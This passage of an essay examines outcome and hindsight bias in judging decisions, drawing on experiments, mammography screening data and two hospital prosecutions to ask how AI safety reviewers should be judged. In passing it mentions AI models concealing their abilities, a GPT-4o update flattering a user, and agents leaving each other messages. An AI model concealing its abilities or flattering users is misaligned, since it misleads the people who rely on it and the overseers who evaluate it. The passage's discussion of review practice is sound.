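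Another result matters more for judging reviewers, because asking what competent peers would have done is one of the best ways to judge a reviewer fairly. Participants also said whether most people in the same situation would have chosen the operation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.04 after success and 3.78 after failure. The difference is small, and the analysis wasn't part of the registered plan, but people's answers seem to shift a little once they know the outcome. Fischhoff's students made a similar mistake about their peers' estimates. Showing the file to actual peers would be safer than imagining what they would say.

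### Anaesthetists judging anaesthetists

Undergraduates and online volunteers might be bad at judging medical decisions. To see whether specialists do better, Caplan, Posner and Cheney recruited 112 practising anaesthetists for *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991). They took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed the patient, temporarily or permanently, and wrote a second version of each that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent.

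The anaesthetists did not know the purpose of the study, and each saw only one version of a case. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. In 15 of the 21 pairs, they rated the care significantly worse when the injury was more severe. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when Caplan and colleagues changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one.

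The size of this effect is easy to misreport. PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011), a summary on a US government website, says that reviewers were about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard. This differs from a 31-point fall in the share who called the care appropriate. If 70% of reviewers called it appropriate after a temporary injury, such a fall would leave 39%, and most reviewers would then have withheld approval. Some of those might have answered "impossible to judge" rather than finding fault.

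The experiment also isolates the effect of outcome less well than Baron and Hershey's. Caplan and colleagues did not give the anaesthetists a fixed probability of injury, so hindsight bias could have contributed. An anaesthetist might also have reasoned that permanent damage pointed to some lapse that the file didn't mention. That suspicion can be sensible in real cases, but it was wrong in the experiment because the researchers had invented half of the endings.

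Cheney later described related work at a conference, according to Cooper (1992) in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*. When pairs of experts independently reviewed the same legal claims, they agreed only slightly about the quality of care if the injury was temporary, but their agreement was fair to good if it was permanent. The higher agreement may have come from a shared tendency to find fault when the harm was severe. If five AI safety experts all condemn a review after a disaster, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, unless they reached their views without knowing about the disaster.

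Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that outcome bias weakens with seniority, but also work suggesting that it gets stronger when people are thinking about their professional identity, so an inquiry can't assume that appointing distinguished specialists will solve the problem.

### Caution that turns out to be unnecessary

People can also mark down a cautious choice when the danger never appears. In Baron and Hershey's third study, the man who took the safe $200 always learned what the gamble would have paid. He scored 15.1 if it would have paid nothing, but only 9.3 if he would have won $300. Across all the gambles, the effect of what he would have won or lost was about half as large as the effect of actually winning or losing.

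In audit experiments by Joseph Brazel and colleagues, supervisors gave lower ratings to auditors who investigated a justified suspicion about a company's accounts and found nothing wrong. An auditor can't know in advance which suspicions will prove correct. If only those earn credit, a junior auditor who wants promotion has a reason not to question doubtful figures, and some fraud will go undetected.

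AI safety reviewers have the same problem. Suppose a red-teamer has good evidence that a model might conceal its abilities, delays the launch by two weeks to investigate, and finds nothing. The delay was worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault was high enough, but the colleagues who missed their launch date will remember that the investigation found nothing. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update "felt" off might have been remembered the same way if OpenAI had held it back and nobody had seen it flatter a user.

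Misses are easier to recognize than false alarms, however. A miss usually leaves a victim or a stolen file, but a company that withholds a model doesn't find out whether the public would have been fine. Outsiders may therefore blame reviewers strongly for missing a danger, while colleagues may be irritated more often, but less openly, by their caution. Which of these influences reviewers more will depend on who decides whether they get another contract.

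### Whether it is a mistake

Judging by results is defensible when the file is incomplete, because the outcome is then evidence about things the judge can't see, as the earlier example of careful and careless sign-offs showed. Baron and Hershey tried to rule out this defence by telling subjects everything the decider knew, but they admit that some subjects may not have believed they had been told everything. A subject could have suspected that the doctor had noticed something about the patient who died that wasn't in the description.

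That suspicion of hidden information can't explain much of the effect in the gambles, because a roulette wheel settled the results and a man choosing between $200 and a gamble had no private knowledge of where it would stop. If the suspicion were the main cause, the effect should have been smaller in the gambles than in the surgical cases, but it was about twice as large on the same scale. The card experiment supports the same conclusion, since the better reasoner lost.

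Some subjects gave odder reasons. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", which treats luck as a skill that would carry over to the next patient. Baron and Hershey suggest that people also apply too broadly a rule that works well in ordinary life, where bad decisions tend to produce bad results.

A more philosophical defence rests on moral luck, the idea that people can deserve more or less blame because of things they didn't control. Thomas Nagel's example is a truck driver who neglects to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he is guilty of the same neglect, but hardly anyone will hold it against him. Many people find it hard to believe that he deserves exactly the same treatment in both cases, even though they struggle to say what he did better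 when no child appeared.

Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from this. But even if luck can affect how guilty someone is or how much compensation he owes, it doesn't affect how well he thought beforehand, which is what Baron and Hershey asked about. An AI safety reviewer who skipped a routine check before a fatal incident may owe more than one who skipped it before an uneventful launch, even though their work was equally poor. Moral luck therefore offers little support for calling a good review incompetent because someone later died.

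Outcome bias was smaller when people saw both outcomes. In the original study, where every student rated both versions, ratings of the doctor's decision were 0.90 points lower after a failure. In the replication, where each participant saw only one version, they were 1.36 points lower on the same scale. For the patient's decision, the difference was 0.25 points in the original study and 0.86 in the replication. Many of the original students said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it regardless of the outcome. This suggests that people who notice they are rating the same decision twice often see no good reason to change their rating, which would make the bias a mistake by their own standards.

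The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies also differed in who took part, when, and what questions they answered first. Students may have repeated a rating just to look consistent. Seeing both endings didn't remove the effect, since in the first study the successful version got the higher rating in 44% of pairs and the failed version in only 9%.

If a judge knows everything the decider knew and is rating how good the decision was, it is a mistake to lower the rating because of the outcome. Outside critics of an AI review rarely know that much, but an investigator who has read the whole file has little excuse for this mistake.

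### Warnings and reconstructions

Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to prevent it. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 study in which Fischhoff explained hindsight bias to participants and told them to avoid it, but they showed it anyway. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concluded that warnings have "no discernible effect". Baron and Hershey reached a similar view of outcome bias, since most of their subjects already accepted that outcomes were irrelevant. An investigator's promise at the start of a report not to use hindsight therefore gives readers very little protection against the bias.

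A more demanding approach is to make judges work through how things looked at the time, for example by listing other ways events could have gone and the facts that pointed towards each. This could plausibly help because Fischhoff thought that people quickly fit a known outcome into everything else they know about an event, and then struggle to imagine it going differently. Listing the alternatives would force them to try. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* says only that reconstructing past perspectives "might help".

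For the 27 June alert at OpenAI, the exercise would involve listing the innocent explanations available to the on-call staff, such as a hacking test behaving normally, alongside the worrying ones. But the person making the list would still know about Hugging Face. In Fischhoff's experiments, knowing the outcome changed which facts people considered relevant even when they tried to ignore it, so the innocent explanations could look weaker now than they did on the day.

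Aiyer and colleagues cite experiments by Sezer and others in which raters who first concentrated on a decision-maker's intentions were less swayed by the result. This suggests that investigators could assess what the reviewer was trying to find out, and whether the plan was suitable, before they discuss the harm. Working in this order adds almost no work, and even if it fails to reduce outcome bias, it should produce a better account of the review.

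Scientists often register their predictions before collecting data, partly because they believe this will stop them from later treating every result as obvious. In a 2026 paper quoted by Rubin, Blank and colleagues ran what they describe as the first test of that belief and found no support for it. They suspect that researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is, in which case there may have been little bias to prevent. A reviewer's dated estimate is still worth having, but it may not change how predictable the failure feels to someone who already knows about it.

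### Blinded review

Blinding means finding judges who don't know the outcome, instead of asking people to ignore it. Fischhoff's students who read no ending were in effect a blinded panel, and the size of the bias is the difference between their answers and everyone else's. Radiologists have used blinded rereading of scans for the same purpose.

Aiyer and colleagues describe a similar experiment in scientific publishing. Peer reviewers each received one of two versions of a fake paper that differed only in their results, and more of them recommended the version with positive findings. Some journals now judge a study's methods before anyone knows the results.

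A famous AI incident may be impossible to disguise from a blinded panel, even if the investigator mixes the file with others. Anyone who works on AI safety would recognise the case in which 1,200 agents left each other messages. The panel also has to be large, because experts disagree even without outcome bias, as Cheney's work on temporary injuries showed. If 7 out of 10 blinded experts would have signed off, the share among all such experts could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. With 35 out of 50, the range narrows to about 55% to 82%.

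Few inquiries can recruit 50 qualified people. A smaller panel can still show that a decision was within the range of reasonable opinion, which is often all that a reviewer needs to establish. When the case can't be disguised, an investigator could use a limited form of Caplan's method and give some panel members a milder version of the incident. Any difference between their ratings and the others' would roughly measure how much the harm influenced the rest of the panel.

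Hiding the outcome from judges discards information, because the outcome can be legitimate evidence about the review when the file is incomplete. The sensible order is to collect ratings before revealing the outcome, then require anyone who changes their rating to say what new fact about the review they inferred from the outcome.

### Holding people to account for process

The remaining remedy is to replace outcome accountability, under which people answer for their results, with process accountability. People then answer for how they reached a decision: what evidence they sought, what alternatives they considered and whether they followed sound methods.

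Telling judges to assess the process isn't enough. Baron and Hershey told their subjects to rate the quality of thinking, and the outcome influenced them anyway. Judges need something specific to compare the work with. Cheney argued for practice guidelines because expert witnesses agreed so little about proper care, although he recognised that guidelines are expensive to write. AI testing has few settled standards, so for now judges often have only an expert's impression to go on.

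The standard also affects people before they decide. Lewis and Simmons, in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, first confirmed that a result can colour a decision that had no effect on it. Participants imagined paying $10 for extra raffle tickets that turned out to make no difference. They rated the purchase 4.59 out of 7 if they won with a ticket they already had, and 3.18 if they lost. (The winners had also started with better odds, so the two cases weren't quite identical.)

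Lewis and Simmons then asked whether people anticipate this and choose accordingly. In a laboratory study, participants could do tedious typing to improve their chances of winning small prizes. The same amount of typing might raise the chance of winning a gift card from 3% to 15%, or from 85% to 97%. Both are improvements of 12 points, but participants were much more willing to work when they were already likely to win. Lewis and Simmons think this is because people expect effort to feel justified if success follows. In a later study, the pattern was stronger among people who expected to judge their own decisions by the outcome.

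The pattern also appeared when the aim was to avoid a loss. In one hypothetical case, a company could lobby against a harmful regulation and cut the regulation's chance of passing from 96% to 81%, or from 19% to 4%. Across such cases, people were more willing to act when the danger was already low. A reviewer who expects to be judged by results could be tempted to do the same. They might put extra work into a model that is probably fine, because a good outcome would make the effort look justified, and less into one that will probably cause trouble anyway. Nobody has shown that AI reviewers do this, but judging them by process would remove one reason to do it.

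Process accountability has its own weakness, which is that people may credit effort that achieves nothing. Baron and Hershey's second study included a woman with a 5% chance of cancer who had agreed with her doctor to begin treatment only if the probability reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. After a positive result, her chance of cancer would be

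(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%.

That is still below 20%, so no result could have justified treatment, and the test had its own costs and risks. Yet doctors who ordered it scored 16.8 when the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 when she had cancer. Doctors who sensibly skipped it scored −1.0 when she was healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. The outcome affected subjects' ratings, but whether the doctor had ordered the test affected them more.

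A process standard that only counts tests would encourage AI reviewers to pad their reports in the same way. A better standard would assess each test a reviewer ran or left out by whether any possible result would have changed the advice.

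## Radiologists who read mammograms as normal

Radiologists who read mammograms, or breast X-rays, do a job much like an AI safety reviewer's. They look for a rare danger, in this case cancer, and either pass a scan as normal or recall the woman for more tests. If they pass a scan that contains a tumour, it may take years for anyone to find out. By then a colleague can compare the old scan with a newer one that shows where the tumour is.

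The match isn't perfect, since a recall is much less disruptive than a delayed launch, and further tests usually show whether the recall was needed. But radiologists have made this decision many millions of times, and cancer registries record what happened next. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), the English programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9 per 1,000 women. Researchers can therefore measure things that are mostly guesswork in AI safety, such as how many dangers a good reviewer misses.

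### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening mammogram and before the next one is due. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) gives a rate of about 29 per 10,000 screenings for England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 1997 and 2003, when screenings were three years apart.

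Some interval cancers had not appeared, or were too small to see, when the radiologist read the scan. Others were present but did not show up on the mammogram. Only those that were visible and overlooked can be the radiologist's mistake. Radiologists look for these by re-examining the old scans, and they typically classify 20–25% of interval cancers as missed.

The share of interval cancers judged to have been missed depends heavily on how radiologists review the earlier scans. For *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six radiologists in Norway used four methods to re-examine the scans of 231 women with interval cancers, mixed with scans from other women.

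| How the radiologists reviewed the scans | Interval cancers judged missed |
|---|---|
| Alone, without knowing who had cancer | 46 (19.9%) |
| In pairs, without knowing who had cancer | 54 (23.4%) |
| Alone, knowing the diagnosis | 83 (35.9%) |
| As a group, knowing the diagnosis | 78 (33.8%) |

At least 37 of the 83 scans faulted by individual reviewers who knew the diagnosis had therefore passed individual review by radiologists who did not. The definition of a miss affected the count even more. When the researchers counted a cancer as missed only if four or more radiologists who did not know the diagnosis had rated the scan "probably malignant", three of the 231 qualified.

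Because the informed readers knew where to look, they may have found real signs that the blinded readers overlooked, and radiologists can learn from those signs. But the original reader did not know where to look, so the blinded readers' figure is the better basis for judging blame. The experiment resembles the one in which anaesthetists rated identical care differently, except that here the judges also learned from the diagnosis where the evidence was.

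Even blinded readers may be unusually suspicious if they know they are taking part in a review. In *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006) mixed old scans into radiologists' daily work, one at a time and with the identifiers changed, so that the radiologists thought they were reading ordinary scans. They flagged 3 of the 21 interval cancers, whereas an ordinary blinded review had classified 6 of the same 21 as missed. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a blinded panel that meets after an AI incident might also be too suspicious.

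A blinded panel also needs some files from reviews that went well. Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, asked five outside experts to read 239 scans without knowing what had happened to the women. At least two experts marked something on 39 of the 91 scans (43%) from women whose cancer turned up at their next screening, and on 43 of the 90 scans (48%) from women who had remained free of cancer. Without the second group, the first figure would have sounded damning. Many of the marks meant only "probably benign", and the experts varied a lot, with one marking 16 of the 91 scans and another marking 45.

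The same problem arises when an investigator shows experts only the file from a failed AI review and 40% of them have doubts. As many might have doubts about a file from an uneventful release.

Reviewers who know the diagnosis don't always classify more cases as missed. When the same five experts later saw the diagnoses and discussed the cases, they classified only 17 of the 91 as missed, because they now required an obvious finding where the tumour was. A strict written definition of a miss can offset much of the effect of hindsight.

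### What the original readers had noticed

In Norway's screening programme, two radiologists read every scan separately, and if either finds it at all suspicious, they discuss whether to recall the woman. Anyone reviewing the case later therefore has a competent peer's opinion of the same scan, formed before the outcome was known. AI investigators rarely have this.

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer missed at screening*, used these records to study 1,007 interval cancers that an informed review had classified. Among the cancers classified as missed, the two radiologists who originally read the scan had independently called it normal in 79% of cases, and at least one had flagged it in the other 21%.

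This suggests that many of the "missed" tumours were hard to see, but it is weaker evidence in the readers' favour than it appears. If one reader flags a scan, the patient is more likely to be recalled and diagnosed early, in which case the tumour does not become an interval cancer. Interval cancers are therefore disproportionately those that both readers passed, and both could have missed a visible tumour through carelessness.

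Sometimes a reader does flag a scan and someone else clears it. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that 37 of 119 interval cancers in a Swiss programme looked suspicious when three radiologists reread the scans. The programme had investigated 15 of those 37 women further at the time, some of them with biopsies, and had not found the cancer. Blaming the first reader in these 15 cases would be as unfair as blaming the testers who thought the GPT-4o update "felt" off.

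*Interval cancers and duty of candour* describes how reviewers in the UK's screening programme sort interval cancers into three categories. "Satisfactory" means that the earlier scan looked normal or harmless. "Satisfactory with learning points" means that it showed signs that are visible with hindsight but were hard to see. "Unsatisfactory" means that it was obviously malignant. According to *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, readers failed to pick up an existing cancer in around 20% of interval cases, usually because the changes were visible only with hindsight. In a small number of cases, other screeners think the reader should have seen the changes. The service must then investigate, tell the woman and offer her a formal apology.

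The middle category is useful because it lets a service learn from a case without accusing anybody. But the people choosing the category know that the woman has cancer, and they may also work with the reader. In Northern Ireland, NIBSP's *Interval cancer protocol* calls for at least two readers from the same unit, and preferably all of them, to assess each case. A national survey also found that NHS units apply the categories differently.

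### The misses to expect from a competent reader

*National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) gives the figures needed to estimate how many cancers a good radiologist misses. It covers 458,175 American scans made from 2011 to 2018 with tomosynthesis, a newer kind of mammography. About 6.6 in every 1,000 scans were of women diagnosed with cancer within a year. Radiologists had recalled 87.4% of these women, a share known as sensitivity.

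A radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year at these average rates can expect

5,000 × 0.0066 = 33 women with cancer,

33 × 0.874 = 29 whom the radiologist recalls, and 4 whom the radiologist passes as normal.

The same radiologist would recall about 390 women who do not have cancer.

The average includes some careless readers, so it doesn't prove that all four misses were innocent. But even a radiologist with a sensitivity of 92.9%, better than about three-quarters of those Onega and colleagues assessed, would miss two or three cancers a year. Many of those tumours weren't visible. In a Dutch study that Houssami and Hunter summarise, reviewers who re-examined the old scans judged that 31% of the interval cancers from the first year after screening had been missed. At that rate, only about one of the average reader's four misses would look like a mistake, even to someone who knew the diagnosis.

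English figures lead to a similar conclusion over a longer period. If a radiologist reads 5,000 women's scans in a year, about 15 of those women would develop an interval cancer in the next three years, at the old rate of 29 per 10,000. If reviewers classified 20% of those cancers as missed, that would be about three from each year's reading. The number may be lower now, because the rate dates from before digital mammography was common.

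Chance makes one year's results unreliable. American experts consider a sensitivity above 75% acceptable, and a radiologist at that limit would miss about eight cancers a year, compared with about four for an average radiologist. If misses occur independently, the average radiologist would miss eight or more in about 6% of years, and the weaker one would miss four or fewer in about 9%. Over ten years, the average radiologist could expect about 41 misses and the weaker one about 82, a gap that chance would very rarely hide.

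None of this excuses any particular miss. A radiologist who missed an obvious tumour because they were looking at a phone was careless, even if it was only their second miss of the year.

### Whether blame leads to more recalls

American radiologists recall many more women after mammograms than British radiologists do. UCSF's *US doctors perform more than twice as many surgical biopsies* (2003) summarises a study in which the radiologist Rebecca Smith-Bindman compared 5.5 million mammograms from the two countries. HealthDay reported that, among women aged 50 to 54 having their first screening, two American programmes recalled nearly 15% and 12.5%, while the British programme recalled 7.6%. The American programmes found slightly fewer cancers per 1,000 mammograms, at 5.8 and 5.9 compared with 6.3 in the British programme.

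Smith-Bindman suggested that fear of malpractice suits might explain the American rate. These suits seek money, unlike the criminal prosecutions some clinicians have faced over errors, but they can still be frightening. The average payment in a mammography case was $438,000 in 2002, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls*.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of that fear, because the two systems differ in many other ways. Tanner reported for CBS News that Britain gave its readers organised training in when to recall a woman, and that doctors who fell below a minimum standard faced more scrutiny. Scientific American's *Doctors Conduct More Breast Cancer Tests But Don't Detect More Cancer* adds that the researchers partly credited Britain's centralised screening. British radiologists could therefore recall fewer women because they get better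 feedback, and might do the same where lawsuits were more common.

A later comparison with Denmark, which von Euler-Chelpin co-wrote (2015), found an even larger gap. The recall rate at a first screening was 17.6% in the United States, 4.3% in Copenhagen and 3.1% in Funen. Sensitivity was about 92% in the United States, 91% in Copenhagen and 93% in Funen. This strengthens the evidence that many American recalls achieve little, but it doesn't show why radiologists make them. Denmark, like Britain, has organised public programmes.

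Comparing American radiologists with one another avoids most of these problems. Joann Elmore, a doctor and researcher, had also found high recall rates in North America. She said in AuntMinnie's *Malpractice fears may initiate more false-positive mammograms in North America* that she suspected malpractice concerns were contributing. In 2005 she and her colleagues tested the idea by matching radiologists' survey answers with their actual recall rates.

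The answers suggested widespread defensive practice. Of the 124 radiologists, about half had faced a malpractice claim and 15% had faced one over a mammogram, according to *Concerns about medical malpractice suits may lead to more diagnostic mammograms*, a US government summary. Three-quarters worried about the effect of lawsuits on mammography, and 58.5% said their concern had moderately or greatly increased the number of biopsies they recommended. About a third had considered giving up reading mammograms.

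Yet the researchers found no significant link between radiologists' recall rates and either whether they had been sued for malpractice or how much they worried about it.

Several explanations could reconcile the two findings. One, which came up in Pal's interview *Part II* (2005), is that nearly all American radiologists read defensively, so no subgroup stands out. If so, the survey couldn't detect the effect, but comparisons between countries could. Fewer than 20 of the radiologists had faced a claim over a mammogram, so the study could also have missed a modest effect. The radiologists had also talked about recommending biopsies, which comes after a recall. They may also have been wrong about their own behaviour.

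Fear of blame remains a plausible cause of some American recalls, but these studies don't show how many. They also give a reason not to rely on interviews alone when studying AI safety reviewers. If reviewers say after a scandal that they have become more cautious, someone should check whether they hold back more models, and whether the ones they hold back are any more dangerous.

Radiologists also overestimate their chance of being sued. In a later study that Radiology Today covered, they put their risk over the next five years at 41% in one survey and 35% in another, but only 8% and 10% reported a recent claim. Professionals hear about the colleague who lost a case but not about the thousands of scans that led to no lawsuit. AI reviewers could easily make the same mistake because they have no figures to correct it.

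The thoughts of quitting matter even if few radiologists acted on them, because careful people may be the most troubled by a miss, and a screening service that loses them could end up with worse readers. The survey can't show whether that happened.

### Judging readers over thousands of scans

Screening programmes avoid much of this trouble by judging radiologists on their long-run rates. The American ranges that Onega and colleagues use limit both missed cancers and unnecessary recalls. A radiologist should find at least 2.5 cancers per 1,000 scans, have a sensitivity above 75%, and recall between 5% and 12% of women. A radiologist who recalled everyone to avoid blame would miss no visible tumours but would far exceed the 12% limit.

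In the latest American figures, from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, 94.3% of the assessed radiologists met the standard for sensitivity using tomosynthesis and 71.5% met the standard for recalls. The consortium assesses only radiologists who have read at least 1,000 tomosynthesis scans. For sensitivity, it also requires at least 10 cancers found at screening, which takes about 1,700 scans at average rates. In the earlier data that Onega and colleagues used, only 84 of 525 radiologists had read enough tomosynthesis scans to receive any rating for them.

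The British programme also sets limits for whole units. Rajan and Sharma (2016), in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016*, describe a rule that units should recall fewer than 10% of women at a first screening, with a target below 7%. Only 19 of the 80 units met the target three years running. Every reader read at least 5,000 mammograms a year in two-thirds of the low-recall units that answered a survey, compared with 44% of the others. Practice may help readers tell harmless shadows from dangerous ones, though the low-recall units may also be better staffed.

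The programme also publishes the number of interval cancers it expects (PHE Screening, *Consolidated breast screening standards published*, 2017), so a unit that met its recall target by passing everyone would eventually attract notice. A director who sees a reader's rates drift can offer training before a case becomes a scandal.

Houssami and Hunter warn against comparing interval cancer rates between programmes, because programmes differ in the underlying cancer risk of the women they screen and in how thoroughly they trace later diagnoses. A reader who works in a clinic for high-risk women will miss more tumours than an equally good colleague elsewhere. Tracing matters most. The National Mammography Database, another American collection, isn't linked to cancer registries in the same way, so it has figures for how many women radiologists recalled and how many cancers they found, but not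 for how many they missed.

### Why AI reviewers have no comparable record

Few AI reviewers will ever assess enough models to produce a useful detection rate. Suppose a reviewer examines 20 models over several years and two of them have a serious hidden fault. A skilled reviewer who catches 90% of such faults has an 81% chance of finding both, and a poor one who catches 50% has a 25% chance. If skilled and poor reviewers are equally common, almost a quarter of those with a perfect record are poor, and 19% of the skilled reviewers have missed at least one fault. This reviewer would have to examine 330 models to encounter as many dangerous cases as the radiologist in the earlier example sees in one year.

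Those models would also differ from one another far more than mammograms do. Radiologists needed new benchmarks when they moved to tomosynthesis, and Onega and colleagues think the acceptable ranges, which were based on older equipment, are probably out of date. A new AI model may have abilities that the last one lacked. A reviewer who was good at getting dangerous instructions out of a chatbot may be poor at predicting what 1,200 cooperating agents will do.

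The faults also aren't independent of each other, whereas one woman's tumour doesn't make the next woman's more likely. The open internet connection at Irregular affected tests for more than one developer, so counting each resulting incident separately would count one mistake several times. If every pair of a reviewer's 20 results has a correlation of 0.5, the 20 together are about as informative about the reviewer's average performance as two independent results.

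AI safety also has no equivalent of a cancer registry. A tumour that a radiologist misses will usually be found later, and further tests show whether a recalled woman has cancer. But a dangerous ability in a released model may go unnoticed because nobody has tried to use it, and people may never learn that an alarm about a withheld model was false.

Developers could partly measure reviewers' skill by mixing models whose hidden flaws they already know into the reviewers' ordinary work, as Gordon and colleagues did with old scans. They could then count how many flaws the reviewers find and how many sound models they wrongly reject. A few dozen such tests would be better evidence of a reviewer's skill than one public incident. But they would measure only how well reviewers find the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant, so a reviewer with an excellent score could still miss a new kind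 of danger.

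## Two hospital prosecutions and the reporting of errors

A radiologist who misses a tumour may be sued, but in a few other medical cases prosecutors have charged clinicians with crimes. These clinicians include Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee children's doctor in England, and RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee. Each made serious mistakes in a hospital that had serious faults of its own, and in both cases the patient died. After the prosecutions, many doctors and nurses said they would be less open about their own errors.

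Whether they became less open matters for AI safety too, because much of what the public knows about the testing failures of July 2026 comes from the organisations that made the mistakes and then disclosed them.

### Hadiza Bawa-Garba

Jack Adcock, a six-year-old with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, arrived at Leicester Royal Infirmary on 18 February 2011. He had pneumonia, which had caused septic shock, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Bawa-Garba first treated him for a stomach infection and dehydration. The times below come from the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Bawa-Garba v GMC* (2018).

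| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.15 am | Jack arrives limp and unresponsive. |
| 10.45 am | Bawa-Garba orders blood tests. |
| 12.01 pm | An X-ray shows signs of pneumonia, but she doesn't look at it yet. |
| 12–3 pm | She is busy with other children, including a baby who needs a lumbar puncture. |
| 3 pm | She sees the X-ray and prescribes antibiotics, which nurses give an hour later. |
| 4.15 pm | She receives the blood results. |
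| 4.30 pm | She tells the consultant, her senior, about the pneumonia and one abnormal result, but says Jack is much better. |
| 6.30 pm | She speaks to the consultant again and raises no concerns. |
| 7.45 pm | Jack's heart fails. He dies at 9.20 pm. |

Prosecution witnesses said that any competent junior doctor would have recognised from Jack's history, symptoms and first blood tests that he was in shock. A defence expert thought his symptoms were subtle and the diagnosis difficult. This disagreement leaves some doubt about whether Bawa-Garba should have recognised shock in the morning, but much less about what she should have done in the afternoon. By 4.15 she had results that pointed to both infection and organ failure, and a consultant was on the ward 15 minutes later. A competent colleague would have treated septic shock as a real risk and asked the consultant to examine Jack.

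Working conditions at the hospital had made such a mistake more likely. Bawa-Garba had recently returned from 14 months of maternity leave, and this was her first shift back in an acute setting. She was covering the admissions unit, the emergency department and a ward, and she worked 12 or 13 hours without a break. A computer failure delayed the blood results, and a nurse turned off Jack's oxygen monitor without telling her. The hospital trust's own investigation also found staff shortages, poor handovers and no system that would automatically have brought a consultant to see him. Managers could have foreseen that a doctor working in these conditions might miss something, even if they couldn't have known which child would be harmed.

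Prosecutors told Bawa-Garba in 2012 that they would not charge her, but reconsidered after an inquest the following year. In 2015 a jury convicted her and the nurse of gross negligence manslaughter, which requires conduct that is "truly exceptionally bad". The judge gave her a suspended two-year sentence. Both sides had agreed not to show the jury the trust's report, and the judge told jurors to set aside any feeling that the hospital was at fault. The verdict is therefore weak evidence of how much of the blame was hers.

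Witnesses put Jack's risk of death on arrival at between 4% and 20.8%. The delays must have lowered his chance of survival, but another child might have survived the same care. In that case, prosecutors couldn't have charged anyone with manslaughter, though the doctor's work would have been just as poor.

A professional tribunal suspended Bawa-Garba for a year. It found that she had fallen far below the expected standard but had since corrected her failings, and was no more likely to lapse suddenly than any other reasonably competent doctor. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient and appealed. In January 2018 the High Court struck her off the medical register, holding that the tribunal had not respected the jury's verdict. The court also relied on guidance that lists serious harm to patients as a reason for striking doctors off, so the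 outcome counted against her under the rules.

The Court of Appeal restored the suspension in August. It reasoned that the jury had to decide whether she was guilty of a past crime, while the tribunal had to decide how best to protect the public in future and could take the hospital's failings into account. The judges called her "a competent and useful doctor" in a passage that Geering (2018) quotes in *No Presumption of Erasure*. A tribunal allowed her to return to work, with conditions, in 2019. Jack's mother publicly opposed the decision.

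### RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, asked for something to calm her before a scan. A doctor ordered the sedative Versed. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, went to get it from an electronic drug cabinet and typed "VE", but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She then used an override, which gives nurses quick access to more drugs in urgent cases, and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet displayed vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

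Vaught was talking to a trainee while she searched. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but didn't check the name. She gave Murphey the injection and left. Staff found Murphey without a pulse about half an hour after Vaught took the drug from the cabinet, and Murphey died early the next morning.

Vaught had several chances to notice that she had the wrong drug. Vecuronium, unlike Versed, is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid. The vial's cap carried a warning about paralysis. NewsChannel 5's *Board votes to revoke former Vandy nurse's license* (2021) quotes a member of the state nursing board as saying that Vaught had ignored "too many nursing flags". Nurses routinely check a drug's name before they inject it, so Vaught was at fault for skipping this check, and would have been even if Murphey had survived.

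It is less clear that Vaught was at fault for leaving the patient. The radiology department's nurses had refused to give the sedative because they thought the patient would need watching. But a colleague on Vaught's unit had told radiology staff that monitoring wasn't necessary, and the hospital's policy didn't explain how to monitor patients after they were given such drugs.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit that collects reports of drug errors, blamed the hospital for much of what happened. According to ISMP's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), Murphey alone had received almost two dozen drugs through overrides in the days before her death. The radiology unit had no barcode scanner, which might have caught the mistake. Nurses elsewhere had already typed "VE" for Versed and taken out the paralysing drug vecuronium, and in 2016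 ISMP had urged hospitals to store such drugs more safely. The people who ran Vanderbilt's drug cabinets had more reason than a ward nurse to know about the earlier errors and the warning, so they could have foreseen the mistake more easily.

When a colleague noticed the wrong vial, Vaught told the doctors at once and filed an error report. Vanderbilt fired her about a week later and did not report the death to the state, though it should have. The case became known after an anonymous tip led to a federal investigation.

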